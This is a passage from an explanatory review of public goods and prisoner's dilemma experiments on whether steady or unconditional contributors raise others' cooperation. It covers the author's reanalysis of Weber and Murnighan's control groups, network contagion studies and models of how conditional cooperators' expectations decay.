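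So one act of cooperation raised the chance of cooperation in return by about 33 percentage points among people who could gain nothing by cooperating, though half or more of them still took the money.

The eight games varied the temptation. Mutual cooperation always paid 500 points each. A second mover who defected on a cooperator got T points, either 600 or 800, and left the first mover with S, which ranged from 20 to 180. Suppose that the second mover gives weight ρ to the first mover's points and 1 − ρ to their own. Cooperating is then worth 500, and defecting is worth (1 − ρ)T + ρS, so it is better to cooperate if

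ρ > (T − 500) / (T − S)

In the game with T = 600 and S = 20, a weight of 0.17 is enough. With T = 800 and S = 180, it takes 0.48. The share of strategies that matched the first mover's choice, whether that was to cooperate or defect, was:

| T | S | Weight needed | Mechanical Turk | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 20 | 0.17 | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| 600 | 40 | 0.18 | 48.1% | 48.3% |
| 600 | 90 | 0.20 | 35.8% | 37.8% |
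| 600 | 180 | 0.24 | 44.3% | 36.4% |
| 800 | 20 | 0.38 | 38.7% | 32.9% |
| 800 | 40 | 0.39 | 34.9% | 38.5% |
| 800 | 90 | 0.42 | 33.0% | 28.0% |
| 800 | 180 | 0.48 | 27.4% | 32.2% |

Tripling the gain from defecting, from 100 points to 300, lowered the share who cooperated by 3 to 17 percentage points, depending on the other payoffs. Making defection more harmful to the first mover raised it by 4 to 12 percentage points. Each effect had a consistent direction across all eight comparisons, but the effect of the gain is better established because it was statistically significant in five of them, while the effect of the harm was significant in only one. Only 13 percent of the workers and 10 percent of the students matched the first mover in all eight.

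Selfish people who make mistakes could produce much the same pattern, because mistakes are more likely when they cost less. To check this, the researchers had another 97 students each make 64 choices as second movers, assuming each time that the first mover had cooperated. In some of these games cooperating paid the second mover more than defecting, so a selfish player would sometimes cooperate. Twelve percent always did what paid them best and 6 percent always cooperated. After allowing for noise in each person's choices, the researchers found that 66 percent of all the second movers gave significant positive weight to the other player's earnings, so most people who cooperate with a cooperator in such games evidently do so on purpose.

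By the same formula, cooperating in Keiffer and Deutsch's game requires giving the partner's payoff a weight of 0.25, close to the weight required in the game with T = 600 and S = 180. In that game, 36 to 44 percent matched the first mover and a few more cooperated regardless. Participants who saw Keiffer and Deutsch's ordinary table of outcomes cooperated with the unconditional cooperator 57 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because this result comes from six people and a different kind of game, but it gives no evidence that people treat a partner who cooperates for 30 rounds worse than one who cooperates once. The formula cannot explain why the decomposed versions turned out so differently, because all four require the same weight. The weight people give to a partner must therefore depend on how the choice looks to them.

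Conditional cooperation may also decline with practice. Brosig and colleagues (2007) had the same people play similar sequential games three times within three months, with new random partners each time, and found less conditional cooperation with each repetition. Because their partners changed, these players could not have learned that a particular partner was harmless. Some of the drift that Lave saw in people facing the "Gandhi strategy" may therefore have come just from playing longer.

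## Does one steady contributor raise what the rest of a group gives?

Weber and Murnighan expected a steady contributor to have more influence in a group than in a pair, and ran four studies to test this. Their results and those of later experiments suggest that one steady contributor leads others to give more, but by much less than Weber and Murnighan reported.

### Steady contributors in other people's data

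The first study used the 35 groups from an experiment by Sonnemans, Schram and Offerman. Steady contributors, who gave in all six rounds, filled 12 of the 140 places in these groups. There were only 80 participants, but some moved between groups and so filled more than one place. Weber and Murnighan ignored the first two rounds, because it takes time to notice that someone is contributing steadily, and left the steady contributors out of the averages. Over the last four rounds, the other members of groups with a steady contributor gave 1.96 times on average, compared with 1.34 times for members of groups without one. Weber and Murnighan describe this as a 60 percent increase, but it is only 46 percent. The difference is significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction.

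Steady contributors earned $7.45 on average and their groupmates $8.08, while members of the other groups earned $5.93. Much of the groupmates' advantage would have arisen even if nobody had responded to the steady contributor. Someone who contributes in every round buys six markers, four more than someone who contributes a third of the time, as members of the other groups did. Those four markers pay each groupmate $1.60, which is most of the $2.15 difference.

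For the second study, Weber and Murnighan used a 1994 experiment by Isaac, Walker and Williams. In it, 108 economics students in groups of four played ten rounds over about a month, for course credit instead of money. In each round, they could contribute any part of 50 tokens. Weber and Murnighan counted students as steady contributors if they gave at least one token in every round, and 19 qualified. Their groupmates saw only the group's results and generally could not tell who had given what.

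The return on contributions (MPCR) also affected how many students contributed steadily in this experiment. It was 0.75 in some groups and 0.30 in others. At 0.75, two people who give everything both come out ahead, since each gets back 1.5 times their own contribution. At 0.30, all four have to give nearly everything before any contributor gains. At the higher return, 13 of 40 students (32.5 percent) contributed in every round, compared with 6 of 68 (8.8 percent) at the lower return. Many of the 13 would presumably have skipped some rounds if the return had been lower, so they were unconditional cooperators only at the return they were offered.

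In groups with a steady contributor, the other members gave in an average of 3.34 of the last six rounds, compared with 1.62 in the remaining groups. They gave 30 percent of their tokens in those rounds, compared with 13 percent. The increase in the amount given came from the groups with the high MPCR. At an MPCR of 0.30, people with a steady contributor in their group gave more often but no more in total.

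Steady contributors earned 2,031 on average at the high MPCR, while members of groups without a steady contributor earned 1,292. At the low MPCR, the averages were 1,034 and 930. These totals do not fit the game as Weber and Murnighan describe it. With 50 tokens a round and an MPCR of 0.30, a group's members can average at most 600 over ten rounds, so either the students had more tokens or the earnings are in a different unit.

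Neither data set can show that the steady contributors caused the extra giving, because being in a generous group may have made it easier for them to contribute every time.

### Planting a contributor

In the third study, Weber and Murnighan randomly assigned 48 students either to ordinary groups of four or to groups in which the fourth member was a confederate who contributed in all 20 rounds. Each player received 60 units a round and either kept them all or put them all into the group account. Each contribution paid 40 units to every member (an MPCR of 0.67). Every unit earned the player a ticket in a lottery with prizes of up to $100. Everyone knew which round would be the last and could see each numbered player's previous choices.

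In the last 16 rounds, participants grouped with a confederate contributed 9.50 times on average, compared with 6.95 times in the control groups. The gap was wider in the last five rounds, when cooperation usually declines. Participants with a confederate contributed 65 percent of the time in those rounds, and control participants 36 percent.

The confederates earned 2,315 units on average and the control participants 2,195, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (Weber and Murnighan give 2,315 as the average for members of the confederates' groups, but their group totals show it must be what the confederates themselves earned. The real participants in those groups earned about 2,757 each.) A confederate made about ten more contributions than an average control participant, each costing 20 units. The three groupmates together made about eight more contributions than three control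 participants, and each of those brought the confederate 40 units. The confederate's extra contributions therefore cost about 200 units and brought in about 320.

The fourth study repeated the game with 69 participants and gave each a sheet describing the other group members as a history student, a part-time university secretary and a PhD student. In some groups the "secretary" was a confederate who always contributed, and in others the "PhD student" was. Participants gave an average of 12.33 times in the last 16 rounds when the PhD student was the steady contributor, 9.73 times when the secretary was, and 4.0 times in control groups without a steady contributor. The confederates also earned more than control group members, with 2,633 units as the PhD student and 2,312 as the secretary, compared with 1,806.

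Every participant ranked the steadily contributing secretary as the least influential member of the group, while 54 percent ranked the steadily contributing PhD student as the most influential or tied for it. Weber and Murnighan take this to mean that a steady contributor can change people's behaviour without their noticing. But the participants may have been nearly right about the secretary, because the contrast with 4.0 depends on which control groups one counts.

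### The missing control groups

One control group in the third study contained a man who contributed in each of the first 18 rounds, and Weber and Murnighan dropped the whole group. His three groupmates had averaged 15.67 contributions each in the last 16 rounds, more than twice the average in the other control groups. When the experimenter asked the man about his choices, he said it had always bothered him that his professors never talked about how other people's choices affect one's own.

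In the fourth study, seven people in five of the nine control groups contributed in every round. Weber and Murnighan treated these five groups as a separate condition, so the figure of 4.0 comes from only the other four control groups.

Removing control groups that contained a steady contributor is understandable, since they are poor examples of a group without one. But nobody could identify these groups until the game was over, and they were mostly groups in which people had given a lot. Removing them therefore lowers the control average, whether or not the steady contributors had influenced anyone. It also undoes the random assignment, because Weber and Murnighan kept the groups with confederates even when a participant in them also contributed every time.

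The published figures are detailed enough to put the missing groups back. What follows is a recalculation and does not appear in the paper. In the third study there were 20 control participants who averaged 6.95, three who averaged 15.67, and the man who gave about 14 times in the last 16 rounds:

(20 × 6.95 + 3 × 15.67 + 14) / 24 = 8.3

In the fourth study, the control groups had 13 people who averaged 11.15 alongside a steady contributor, seven steady contributors who gave all 16 times, and 16 people who averaged 4.0:

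(13 × 11.15 + 7 × 16 + 16 × 4.0) / 36 = 8.9

The groups with confederates had 18 participants at 12.33 and 15 at 9.73, or 11.1 on average.

| | With a confederate | Control groups as published | All control groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 3 | 9.5 | 6.95 | 8.3 |
| Study 4 | 11.1 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

The effect shrinks from about 2.5 contributions to 1.2 in the third study, and from about 7 to 2.2 in the fourth. For the secretary alone, it falls from 5.7 to 0.8. The two studies used the same game and payoffs, so one would expect their control groups to behave alike. Their averages are close when every group is included, at 8.3 and 8.9, but the published averages are far apart, at 6.95 and 4.0.

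Across both studies combined, groups averaged 10.5 of the possible 16 contributions (65 percent) with a confederate and 8.7 (54 percent) without. This difference of 1.8 would not be significant in a conventional two-tailed test, because there were few groups and the control groups varied so much that their average alone has a standard error of at least one contribution.

This comparison may understate the confederates' effect. If the steady contributors in the control groups were as influential as the confederates, many control participants had already received the treatment. In the fourth study, 16 of the 36 had at least one other steady contributor in their group. Planting a confederate would therefore have changed the situation for only 20 in every 36 participants, and dividing 2.2 by that fraction gives an effect of about 4 contributions. This estimate is generous because it assumes that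 none of the seven steady contributors was a conditional cooperator who happened to have cooperative groupmates. It is still little more than half of the published difference.

The third study's result for the last five rounds is more robust. Putting the dropped group back raises the control participants' contribution rate in those rounds to about 45 percent, still well below the 65 percent in groups with a confederate. A steady contributor may do more to slow the usual decline in contributions than to raise them early on.

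Including the missing groups also changes the earnings comparison, because their members cooperated so much that they must have earned a lot. In the third study, it raises the control average to between 2,300 and 2,350 units, depending on what happened in the first four rounds, so the confederates' 2,315 is no longer a gain. In the fourth study, the confederates averaged 2,487 and all the controls between 2,260 and 2,400, which leaves a modest advantage.

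### Norms and motives

To test their idea about norms, Weber and Murnighan had participants rate four statements after the last round, including "I felt good when I put my units in the group account" and one saying that contributing was morally right. Scores were higher in groups with a confederate, but the difference in the third study (19.4 against 17.8) could easily have been due to chance. The difference in the fourth study was clearer (15.6 against 12.3). Combining the two studies, they estimated that perceived norms accounted for between 0.18 and 1.65 extra contributions.

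Even the top of that range is only about a third of the 4.8-contribution difference between the two sets of participants in this analysis, which again left out the control groups with steady contributors. A more serious problem is that participants answered after 20 rounds of play, and someone who has just contributed 15 times has good reason to say that it felt good and was right. Weber and Murnighan acknowledge that the ratings may be a result of the contributions. To find out whether a steady contributor first changes what people expect or approve of, experimenters have to ask people before they choose.

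The participants' own motives mattered less than the experiments on pairs would suggest. In the third study, people with prosocial motives gave 9.88 times and the more selfish "proselfs" 6.74 times, but the confederate's effect did not differ significantly between the two types. In the fourth study, motives made no detectable difference. The researchers could classify only 35 and 46 people in the two studies, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

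### Planted contributors in a network

Suri and Watts (2010), in *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, tested planted contributors on a larger scale and could also see whether the effect reached people who had no direct contact with one. They recruited players through Mechanical Turk and arranged them in networks of 24, with five fixed neighbours per player. In each of ten rounds, each player received 10 points, and every point a player contributed paid 0.4 points to that player and 0.4 to each neighbour. In most of the networks, a player's neighbours had other neighbours whom the player never saw, so a change in one person's behaviour could in principle spread beyond that person's own neighbours.

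In one series of experiments, Suri and Watts had a computer play four of the 24 positions and either always give 10 points or always give nothing. They spread the four out so that nearly every human player had exactly one as a neighbour, and did not mention that some players might be programs. People gave more than in all-human networks when the computer always gave, and less when it never did. The computer players that always gave raised contributions in all five network shapes tested, from separate cliques of six to a random network.

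For every point the planted players gave beyond what humans usually gave, the 20 human players together gave an additional 0.80 to 1.38 points, depending on the network. Each planted player had about five human neighbours, so each neighbour gave roughly a fifth of a point more.

Another series of 20 experiments placed the planted contributors side by side in two pairs, so that some people had two of them as neighbours and others had none but were two steps away. People two steps away gave slightly less than people in the same positions in all-human networks. People with two planted neighbours gave more than people with none, but less than people with one. Suri and Watts concluded that anyone with a limited supply of steady contributors should spread them widely.

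### Does the effect travel?

This contradicted *Cooperative Behavior Cascades in Human Social Networks* (Fowler and Christakis, 2009), which had reported that cooperation spreads from person to person to person. The paper reanalysed an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which 240 people played six rounds in groups of four, with 20 tokens and an MPCR of 0.4. The groups changed after every round so that nobody met the same person twice. If Ann was generous in Ben's group in the first round and Ben was then generous in Carl's group in the second, Ben could not have been repaying Ann, and Carl had never met her.

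Fowler and Christakis found that for each extra token one member gave, each groupmate gave 0.19 more in the next round, when they played with new people. Those new people then gave 0.07 more in the round after that. The effect reached a third step only when players could punish each other. People also kept giving more for several rounds after meeting a generous groupmate. Adding up the statistically significant effects, Fowler and Christakis calculated that one extra token in the first round led the three groupmates to give a total of 1.8 more tokens over the rest of the game, and nine other people to give a total of 1.2 more. They describe this as a tripling of the original contribution.

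The estimated total is probably too high. Fowler and Christakis used a statistical method that estimates what people would have given if contributions could go below 0 or above 20. Many people gave exactly 0 or 20, so their actual contributions changed less than these estimates. The experiments also didn't include a player planted to give generously. Because groups were assigned at random, it is reasonable to treat the direct effect as causal, but the total comes from adding many small estimates from different rounds.

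Suri and Watts replied that the two studies measured different things. In the Fehr and Gächter data, part of the apparent chain of influence is one person's behaviour persisting from round to round as the groups change. In Suri and Watts's fixed networks, influence had to pass from one person to another, and they found no sign that it did.

*Direct and Indirect Influence of Altruistic Behavior in a Social Network* (Liu, Safin and colleagues, 2015) used a simpler test. A student played a public goods game with a partner who, unknown to the student, was a computer that gave either 9 or 1 of its 10 tokens. The student then played a second game with a new partner. Another student's first partner gave exactly what the first student had given in that second game, and this student then also played with someone new. Generosity could therefore spread along only one path.

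Students who had met the generous computer gave their next partner 4.84 tokens on average, and those who had met the selfish one gave 2.90. One step further from the computer, the averages were 3.81 and 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The selfish computer also had more influence than the generous one. Students cut their contributions significantly after meeting the selfish computer, from 4.48 tokens to 2.81, but the rise after meeting the generous one, from 4.28 to 4.70, could have been due to chance.

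These results conflict less than they seem to. In the chain, eight extra tokens from the computer led the first student to give about two more, or 0.24 per token. If the next student responded equally strongly to the first, the effect on them would be 0.24 × 0.24, or about 0.06 per token, close to the measured 0.04. The eight extra tokens would then raise the next student's contribution by only about half a token, which an experiment with 62 students in that position could not reliably detect. By the same reasoning, the 0.19 that Fowler and Christakis found for direct contact implies about 0.04 at the second step, just inside the margin of error around their estimate of 0.07. All three studies are compatible with a real influence that shrinks to a fifth or a quarter of its size with each step, which would hardly amount to a cascade.

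Jordan, Rand and colleagues, in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, found that in networks whose ties changed more often, selfishness was contagious but cooperation was not. They suggest that people in such networks cooperate to attract new partners, whatever their current neighbours do. *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks* reports that people responded to their groupmates' contributions in all five versions of a public goods experiment, and that how far the effect spread and how long it lasted depended on the rules for punishment.

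*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) used AI agents in place of people to try to reproduce the cascades. Sixteen agents played five rounds in changing groups of four. Several changes to the agents' instructions affected how much they gave, but these effects were already present in the first round, before any agent had seen what the others gave. The simulation therefore could not show that cooperation had spread from one group to another.

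### How large is the response, and does it pay?

The experiments are easier to compare if one asks how much more each groupmate or neighbour gives for every extra token from a single contributor:

| Experiment | Response per extra token |
|---|---|
| Weber and Murnighan, Study 3, all control groups | 0.15 |
| Weber and Murnighan, Study 4, all control groups | 0.32 |
| Suri and Watts, five network shapes | 0.16 to 0.28 |
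| Fowler and Christakis, next round, new partners | 0.19 |
| Liu and colleagues, next game, new partner | 0.24 |

With the control averages that Weber and Murnighan published, their figures would be 0.28 and 0.60, and the second would be far from all the other estimates. The estimates in the table agree partly by luck, because each is so uncertain, and the last two rows describe what people gave to strangers after meeting a generous partner once. Still, a response of about a fifth or a quarter of a token is the best available guess.

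Whether that is enough to repay the steady contributor depends on the MPCR. In a group of n players with an MPCR of m, an extra token costs the giver 1 − m. If each of the other n − 1 players responds by giving r more, the giver gets back m for each of those tokens. Steady giving therefore pays for itself if

(n − 1) × r × m > 1 − m

For a steady contributor in a group of four to come out ahead, r has to exceed 0.11 at an MPCR of 0.75, 0.17 at 0.67, 0.50 at 0.40, and 0.78 at 0.30. A response of 0.2 to 0.25 is enough at the two higher MPCRs but far too small at the two lower ones. Weber and Murnighan conclude that steady contributors are "saviors rather than suckers", but both of their experiments with confederates used an MPCR of 0.67. At 0.40, the value in many other experiments, a steady contributor with the same influence would lose more than half of what the extra giving cost.

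Gill, Packer and Van Bavel (2013), in *More to morality than mutualism*, argue that it is hard to explain consistent contributors by a desire for mutual benefit. That explanation is more plausible when the return is high, since steady giving may then earn the contributor about as much as holding back. It is much less plausible for the few students who gave in every round at an MPCR of 0.30.

*When cooperation begets cooperation* (McAuliffe, Wrangham and colleagues, 2015) describes a parallel outside the laboratory, in a study of supermarket cashiers by Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti. When cashiers who were 10 percent more productive came on shift, slow cashiers sped up by 4 percent, even though they could have left more of the work to their faster colleagues, much as free riders leave the giving to others. The fast cashiers did not slow down when they worked with slow ones.

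### Does steadiness matter, or only generosity?

A steady contributor is also unusually generous, so the experiments with confederates cannot show whether people respond to the consistency or just to the larger total. *Ripples in the pond* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) separated the two by keeping the partners' average contribution rate at 66.7 percent in both conditions. Each of the 108 participants played 15 rounds with three simulated partners, at an MPCR of 0.6. In one condition, a single partner always contributed, so the other two contributed half the time.

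Participants with a steady partner gave an average of 6.47 times in the last ten rounds, compared with 5.56 times for the rest. Steadiness itself therefore seems to increase giving, even when the steady partner's groupmates are less generous than usual. But the evidence is not strong. Zhang and colleagues call their experiment a pre-study and calculate that the data are only about twice as likely if the effect exists as if it does not.

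The participants then played another 15 rounds in a new group, where nobody contributed every time. Those who had previously met a steady contributor gave an average of 6.72 times in the last ten rounds, compared with 5.54 for the others. In the first round, 85 percent of them contributed, compared with 67 percent of the others. This carry-over is larger than Liu and colleagues found after a single generous partner, perhaps because 15 rounds affect people more than one round does. But the new partners were also simulated, so the experiment could not show whether the participants then influenced anyone else.

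*How Consistent Contributors Inspire Individuals to Cooperate* (2019) reports an experiment with 196 students in 49 groups of four. They played a threshold game, in which a group received a return only if enough members contributed. In about half of the groups, a computer played a fifth member that always contributed. To keep this extra contributor from making the threshold easier to reach, the researchers raised it from two contributors to three in those groups. Two of the four students still had to contribute, and once they noticed the steady contributor, their incentives were the same as in the control groups. The groups with a steady contributor nevertheless cooperated more and earned more. The researchers had grouped the students by social motive beforehand, and the effect appeared in both the prosocial and the selfish groups.

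## How do steady contributors change what conditional cooperators expect?

Contributions usually fall over the rounds of a public goods game, and a steady contributor seems to slow the fall. The fall is better explained by what conditional cooperators expect of one another than by people gradually learning that free riding pays. When James Andreoni restarted the game in a 1988 experiment, contributions recovered, which should not happen if players had simply learned to free ride. Those expectations also suggest how a steady contributor affects a group.

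### Why contributions decay

Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, measured expectations and willingness to contribute separately. Their 140 Zurich students filled in the same kind of contribution table as in the 2001 experiment. They also played ten ordinary rounds in groups of four that changed every round, with 20 tokens and an MPCR of 0.4. In each round they estimated the average contribution of the other three and earned a small bonus for accuracy.

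Contributions started at about 8 tokens and fell in all six sessions, and so did the estimates. In almost every round, people gave less than they expected the others to give. Fischbacher and Gächter found that expectations followed a simple rule:

new expectation = 0.118 + 0.569 × old expectation + 0.415 × what the others just gave

The two weights add up to almost exactly 1, so people moved about two fifths of the way from their old expectation towards what they had just seen. Their expectations fell only when others gave less than they had expected. If everyone had given exactly what they expected of others, expectations would have stayed accurate and contributions would have stayed near 8 tokens.

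The contribution tables explain why that did not happen. Averaged over all participants, they came close to a straight line:

contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × average contribution of the others

Someone who follows this line gives less than the others whenever the others give more than about 1.7 tokens. Each person gives slightly less than they expect from the rest, so the total disappoints everyone. In the next round they all expect less, and again give slightly less than that.

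Fischbacher and Gächter checked this by simulating players who formed expectations by the estimated rule and based their contributions on those expectations and the students' own tables. The simulated contributions fell much as the real ones had. When they gave every simulated player the same average table, contributions fell almost as far, except in the last few rounds. Contributions can therefore decline without any free riders, although free riders speed up the decline.

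### One steady contributor in a group of four

People were more responsive in the ten rounds than in their tables. Fischbacher and Gächter's estimates together imply that people contributed about 0.77 tokens more for each extra token they expected of the others. Some of that increase may only reflect generous people also being optimistic, but 0.75 is still a reasonable value for a worked example.

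Suppose each conditional cooperator gives 0.75 times what the others gave on average in the previous round. If everyone in the group follows this rule and starts by giving 8 tokens, each player gives 6 in the second round, 4.5 in the third and 0.6 in the tenth, with contributions approaching zero after that.

Now let one of the four always give 20. Each of the remaining three sees one contribution of 20 and two of c, the amount that the conditional cooperators currently give. Their next contribution is

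c′ = 0.75 × (20 + 2c) / 3 = 5 + 0.5c

The three players' contributions settle at 10 tokens each, where c′ equals c. If they start at 8, they rise to 9, 9.5 and 9.75 in successive rounds, and if they start at 20, they fall to 15, 12.5 and 11.25. The three still give less than the average they see, but that average can no longer fall to zero, because one of the three contributions each of them sees is always 20.

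The fund then holds 50 tokens and pays each player 20. The steady contributor kept nothing and so earns 20, the same as if nobody had contributed. The others kept 10 tokens each and earn 30. At an MPCR of 0.4, the steady contributor breaks even when each groupmate gives half a token for every token the steady contributor gives, as happens here.

Replacing just one of the three conditional cooperators with a free rider lowers what the other two contribute. Each now sees contributions of 20, 0 and c, so their rule becomes c′ = 5 + 0.25c and their contributions settle at 6.67.

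| Group with one steady contributor | Each conditional cooperator gives | Steady contributor earns | Conditional cooperators earn | Free riders earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three conditional cooperators | 10 | 20 | 30 | |
| Two, and one free rider | 6.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 33.3 |
| One, and two free riders | 5 | 10 | 25 | 30 |

A free rider reduces a group's total contributions both by giving nothing and by lowering what the conditional cooperators give. De Oliveira, Croson and Eckel (2015), in *One bad apple*, found both effects in the laboratory, and the second grew with the number of selfish members. Telling players which types were in their group did not change these results.

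The example exaggerates the speed of the response, because its players expect others to give whatever they gave in the last round. Suppose instead that their expectations move only 0.4 of the way towards that amount each round, roughly as the Zurich students' did. Contributions settle at the same levels as before, but more slowly. A group of four conditional cooperators that starts at 8 tokens is still giving 3.1 each in the tenth round, and averages 5.2 over the ten rounds. If a steady contributor replaces one of them, the other three average 9.1. The steady contributor gives 14.8 tokens more per round than an ordinary member would have, and each of the others responds by giving 3.9 more, or 0.26 per extra token.

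That is close to the fifth or quarter of a token that the experiments in the previous section found. Short experiments may understate what a steady contributor can eventually do, since the response in this example would reach 0.5 if the game went on long enough. But over the first ten rounds, the steady contributor earns less than a fourth conditional cooperator would have in their place, about 18.9 a round instead of 23.1, because a group whose contributions are declining still produces something.

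### Larger groups

The same reasoning works for a group of any size. Let one of n players always give z, and let each of the others give a fraction b of the average they see. Everyone else's contribution settles at

c = bz / (n − 1 − b(n − 2))

With b = 0.75, z = 20 and n = 4, c is 15 / 1.5, or 10. As n grows, the steady contributor becomes a smaller part of what each person sees, and c falls towards zero. The conditional cooperators' total contribution still rises, because there are more of them, and approaches bz / (1 − b), which is 60 tokens here.

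Whether the steady contributor does better or worse in a large group depends on what happens to the MPCR. If it stays at 0.4, each token is worth more in total as the group grows. If the experimenter instead always multiplies the fund by 1.6, the MPCR falls because the fund is divided among more people.

| Players | Each conditional cooperator gives | All of them give | Steady contributor earns, MPCR always 0.4 | Steady contributor earns, fund always multiplied by 1.6 |
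|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 24 | 17.6 | 23.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 5 | 45 | 26 | 10.4 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 51.8 | 28.7 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 58.2 | 31.3 | 1.3 |

In a group of 100, one steady contributor barely changes what any other member does. The many small responses can still make up for the contribution if the good is something like clean air, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. If members instead divide a fixed return, the contributor loses almost all of what they put in. Both columns assume that everyone else is a conditional cooperator, which becomes less likely as the group grows.

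### What leaders do to followers' expectations

In the worked example, the steady contributor affects expectations only by adding 20 tokens to the average that everyone else sees. A visible contributor might also change what people expect from the other members. Economists have studied this in "leading by example" experiments, in which one member contributes first and the others see the amount before they decide.

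In *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, Gächter and Renner (2014) ran ten rounds with 24 fixed groups of four at the University of Erfurt, again with 20 tokens and an MPCR of 0.4. In half of the groups, the experimenters picked one member at random to contribute first in all ten rounds. The instructions never called this person a leader. After seeing the leader's contribution, each follower estimated what the other two followers would give. This estimate excluded the leader's contribution, so a larger contribution from the leader would not automatically raise it.

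In the first round, leaders gave between 5 and 20 tokens, and larger contributions strongly raised what followers expected of each other. Followers then contributed close to what they expected from the others. In later rounds, each extra token from the leader raised a follower's estimate of what the other followers would give by 0.37 tokens, while each extra token those followers had given in the previous round raised it by 0.52. Followers thus used the leader's contribution to predict what the others would do, but gave more weight to what the others had already done.

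This makes the opening rounds especially important. Gächter and Renner (2018), in *Leaders as role models and ‘belief managers’ in social dilemmas*, conclude that a leader "can hardly correct" a poor start, because by then the followers are watching each other. In the simple example above, a group settles at 10 tokens wherever it begins. But if people learn slowly and there are only ten rounds, someone who becomes generous in the sixth may not have enough time to change what the others do.

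Despite this influence, groups with a leader did not contribute more. They averaged 9.64 tokens per person, compared with 10.24 in groups where everyone chose simultaneously, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The leaders were not steady contributors. They gave 1.63 tokens more than their followers on average, noticed that the followers were giving less, and cut back over the rounds. Eisenkopf and Koelpin (2021) point out that leaders in this experiment and in one by Sabrina Teyssier behaved almost exactly like conditional cooperators, and that a leader's effect must eventually disappear if the followers keep giving less and the leader adjusts. Gächter and Renner say that good leaders need to be "thick-skinned".

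If a leader gave 20 tokens every round, followers would end up giving about 16 each, according to Gächter and Renner's estimated equations. The leader would then earn about 27 a round, well above the 20 earned when everyone free rides. This is only a rough guess, because the equations were estimated from leaders who adjusted to their followers. A follower who sees the leader give 20 tokens for the eighth time while the others give 5 may respond quite differently from a follower whose leader has come down to 7.

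Yu and Kocher (2020) list several other experiments in which leading by example raised contributions and several in which the effect was weak or absent. The leader's character may explain some of the difference. In *Who Makes a Good Leader*, Gaechter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009) examined whether leaders' cooperativeness or their optimism about others matters more, and found that groups did best when their leaders were inclined to cooperate. This matters for steadiness because a leader who gives only out of optimism has a reason to stop once followers give less than expected.

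### Which group member do people follow?

The result of the worked example depends heavily on its assumption that people respond to the average contribution. A conditional cooperator sees contributions of 20, c and c, so the lowest and the middle contributions are both c. If conditional cooperators gave 0.75 times the lowest or the middle contribution, their contributions would decay to zero exactly as they would without the steady contributor. If they gave 0.75 times the highest, their contributions would go straight to 15 tokens and stay there.

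Croson, Fatas and Neugebauer (2005), in *Reciprocity, Matching and Conditional Cooperation in Two Public Goods Games*, found that participants matched what the others contributed in a linear game, but matched the smallest contribution in a "weakest link" game, where that minimum determines how much everyone gets. A steady contributor should therefore have little influence in a weakest-link game, because giving more than the others is wasted unless everyone else also gives more.

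Even in the linear game, people seem more interested in low contributors than in high ones. *How Unconditional is Conditional Cooperation* describes an experiment in Prague in which 88 participants filled in separate tables for the others' minimum, median, average and maximum contributions. They could then pay to make one of the tables more likely to count. Of the 37 who paid, 24 chose the minimum, 11 the average and 2 the median. Nobody chose the maximum, the only one of the four that would always reveal a steady contributor. Yet when participants in the same experiment saw all three individual contributions, their responses followed the average most closely, apparently without their realising it.

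Van den Berg, Molleman and colleagues (2015), in *Human cooperation in groups*, tested uneven contributions more directly. They asked 240 people in Groningen how many of 20 points they would give in response to different combinations of contributions from three others, at an MPCR of 0.5. Some combinations had the same average but different spreads. The results exclude 22 people who gave the same amount whatever the others did.

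| What the other three gave | Average response | Gave nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 0 | 4.32 | 42% |
| 20, 0, 0 | 3.74 | 53% |
| 10, 10, 10 | 7.65 | 15% |
| 20, 10, 0 | 6.90 | 30% |
| 20, 10, 10 | 9.42 | 14% |
| 20, 20, 0 | 8.30 | 32% |

The others' average contribution mattered most, but in each pair people gave roughly a tenth less when the same total was spread more unevenly. The second row shows the situation of someone grouped with one full contributor and two free riders. When all three others gave nothing, 95 percent of people also gave nothing, so the lone contributor's 20 points raised each person's contribution by a little under 4 points, or just under a fifth of a point per point. This is again close to the response in the experiments with planted contributors, though here there were no later rounds in which people could build on it.

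Forty percent of people gave less when contributions were more uneven, and 25 percent gave more. Van den Berg and colleagues found that those who gave more had also contributed 72 percent more in ten earlier, ordinary rounds. A lone generous member therefore seems to encourage people who are already fairly cooperative, while others pay more attention to the free riders.

In *Conditioning on What*, Hartig, Irlenbusch and Kölle (2014) found that most conditional cooperators followed the average, but more of the rest followed a low contributor than a high one. Showing individual contributions instead of just the average raised giving, particularly when the contributions were similar. Making a steady contributor visible may therefore help least in the groups that most need one, because everyone there can also see who is giving nothing. In *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in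 public good games*, showing players how contributions were distributed made no clear difference to average giving.

### A new forecast or a new standard?

A steady contributor could raise giving by changing what people predict or what they consider appropriate. For example, someone who gives 0.75 times what they expect from others gives 6 tokens when they expect 8. If a steady contributor raises that expectation to 12, the person moves to a different row of their contribution table and gives 9, with no change in attitude. If the person still expects 8 but now thinks that decent people match the others in full, the entries in the table change and the person gives 8.

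Gächter and Renner's results suggest that leaders influence followers by changing what they expect others to contribute. Followers who expected a given amount from the others contributed almost the same amount as people with that expectation in groups without a leader. Each extra token people expected went with 0.92 more tokens contributed in groups with a leader and 0.89 in groups without one. If leaders had made followers feel that they ought to give more, followers should have given more than people with the same expectation in groups without a leader.

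The Zurich experiment also suggests that contribution tables are hard to change. Participants filled in the tables before the ten rounds in half the sessions and afterwards in the other half, and Fischbacher and Gächter found no significant difference between the two sets of tables. Watching cooperation decline for ten rounds lowered what people expected others to give, but apparently not what they were willing to give in return for a given contribution. None of these groups had a planted steady contributor, though, and seeing someone contribute steadily might change how much people are willing to give in return, even if a general decline does not.

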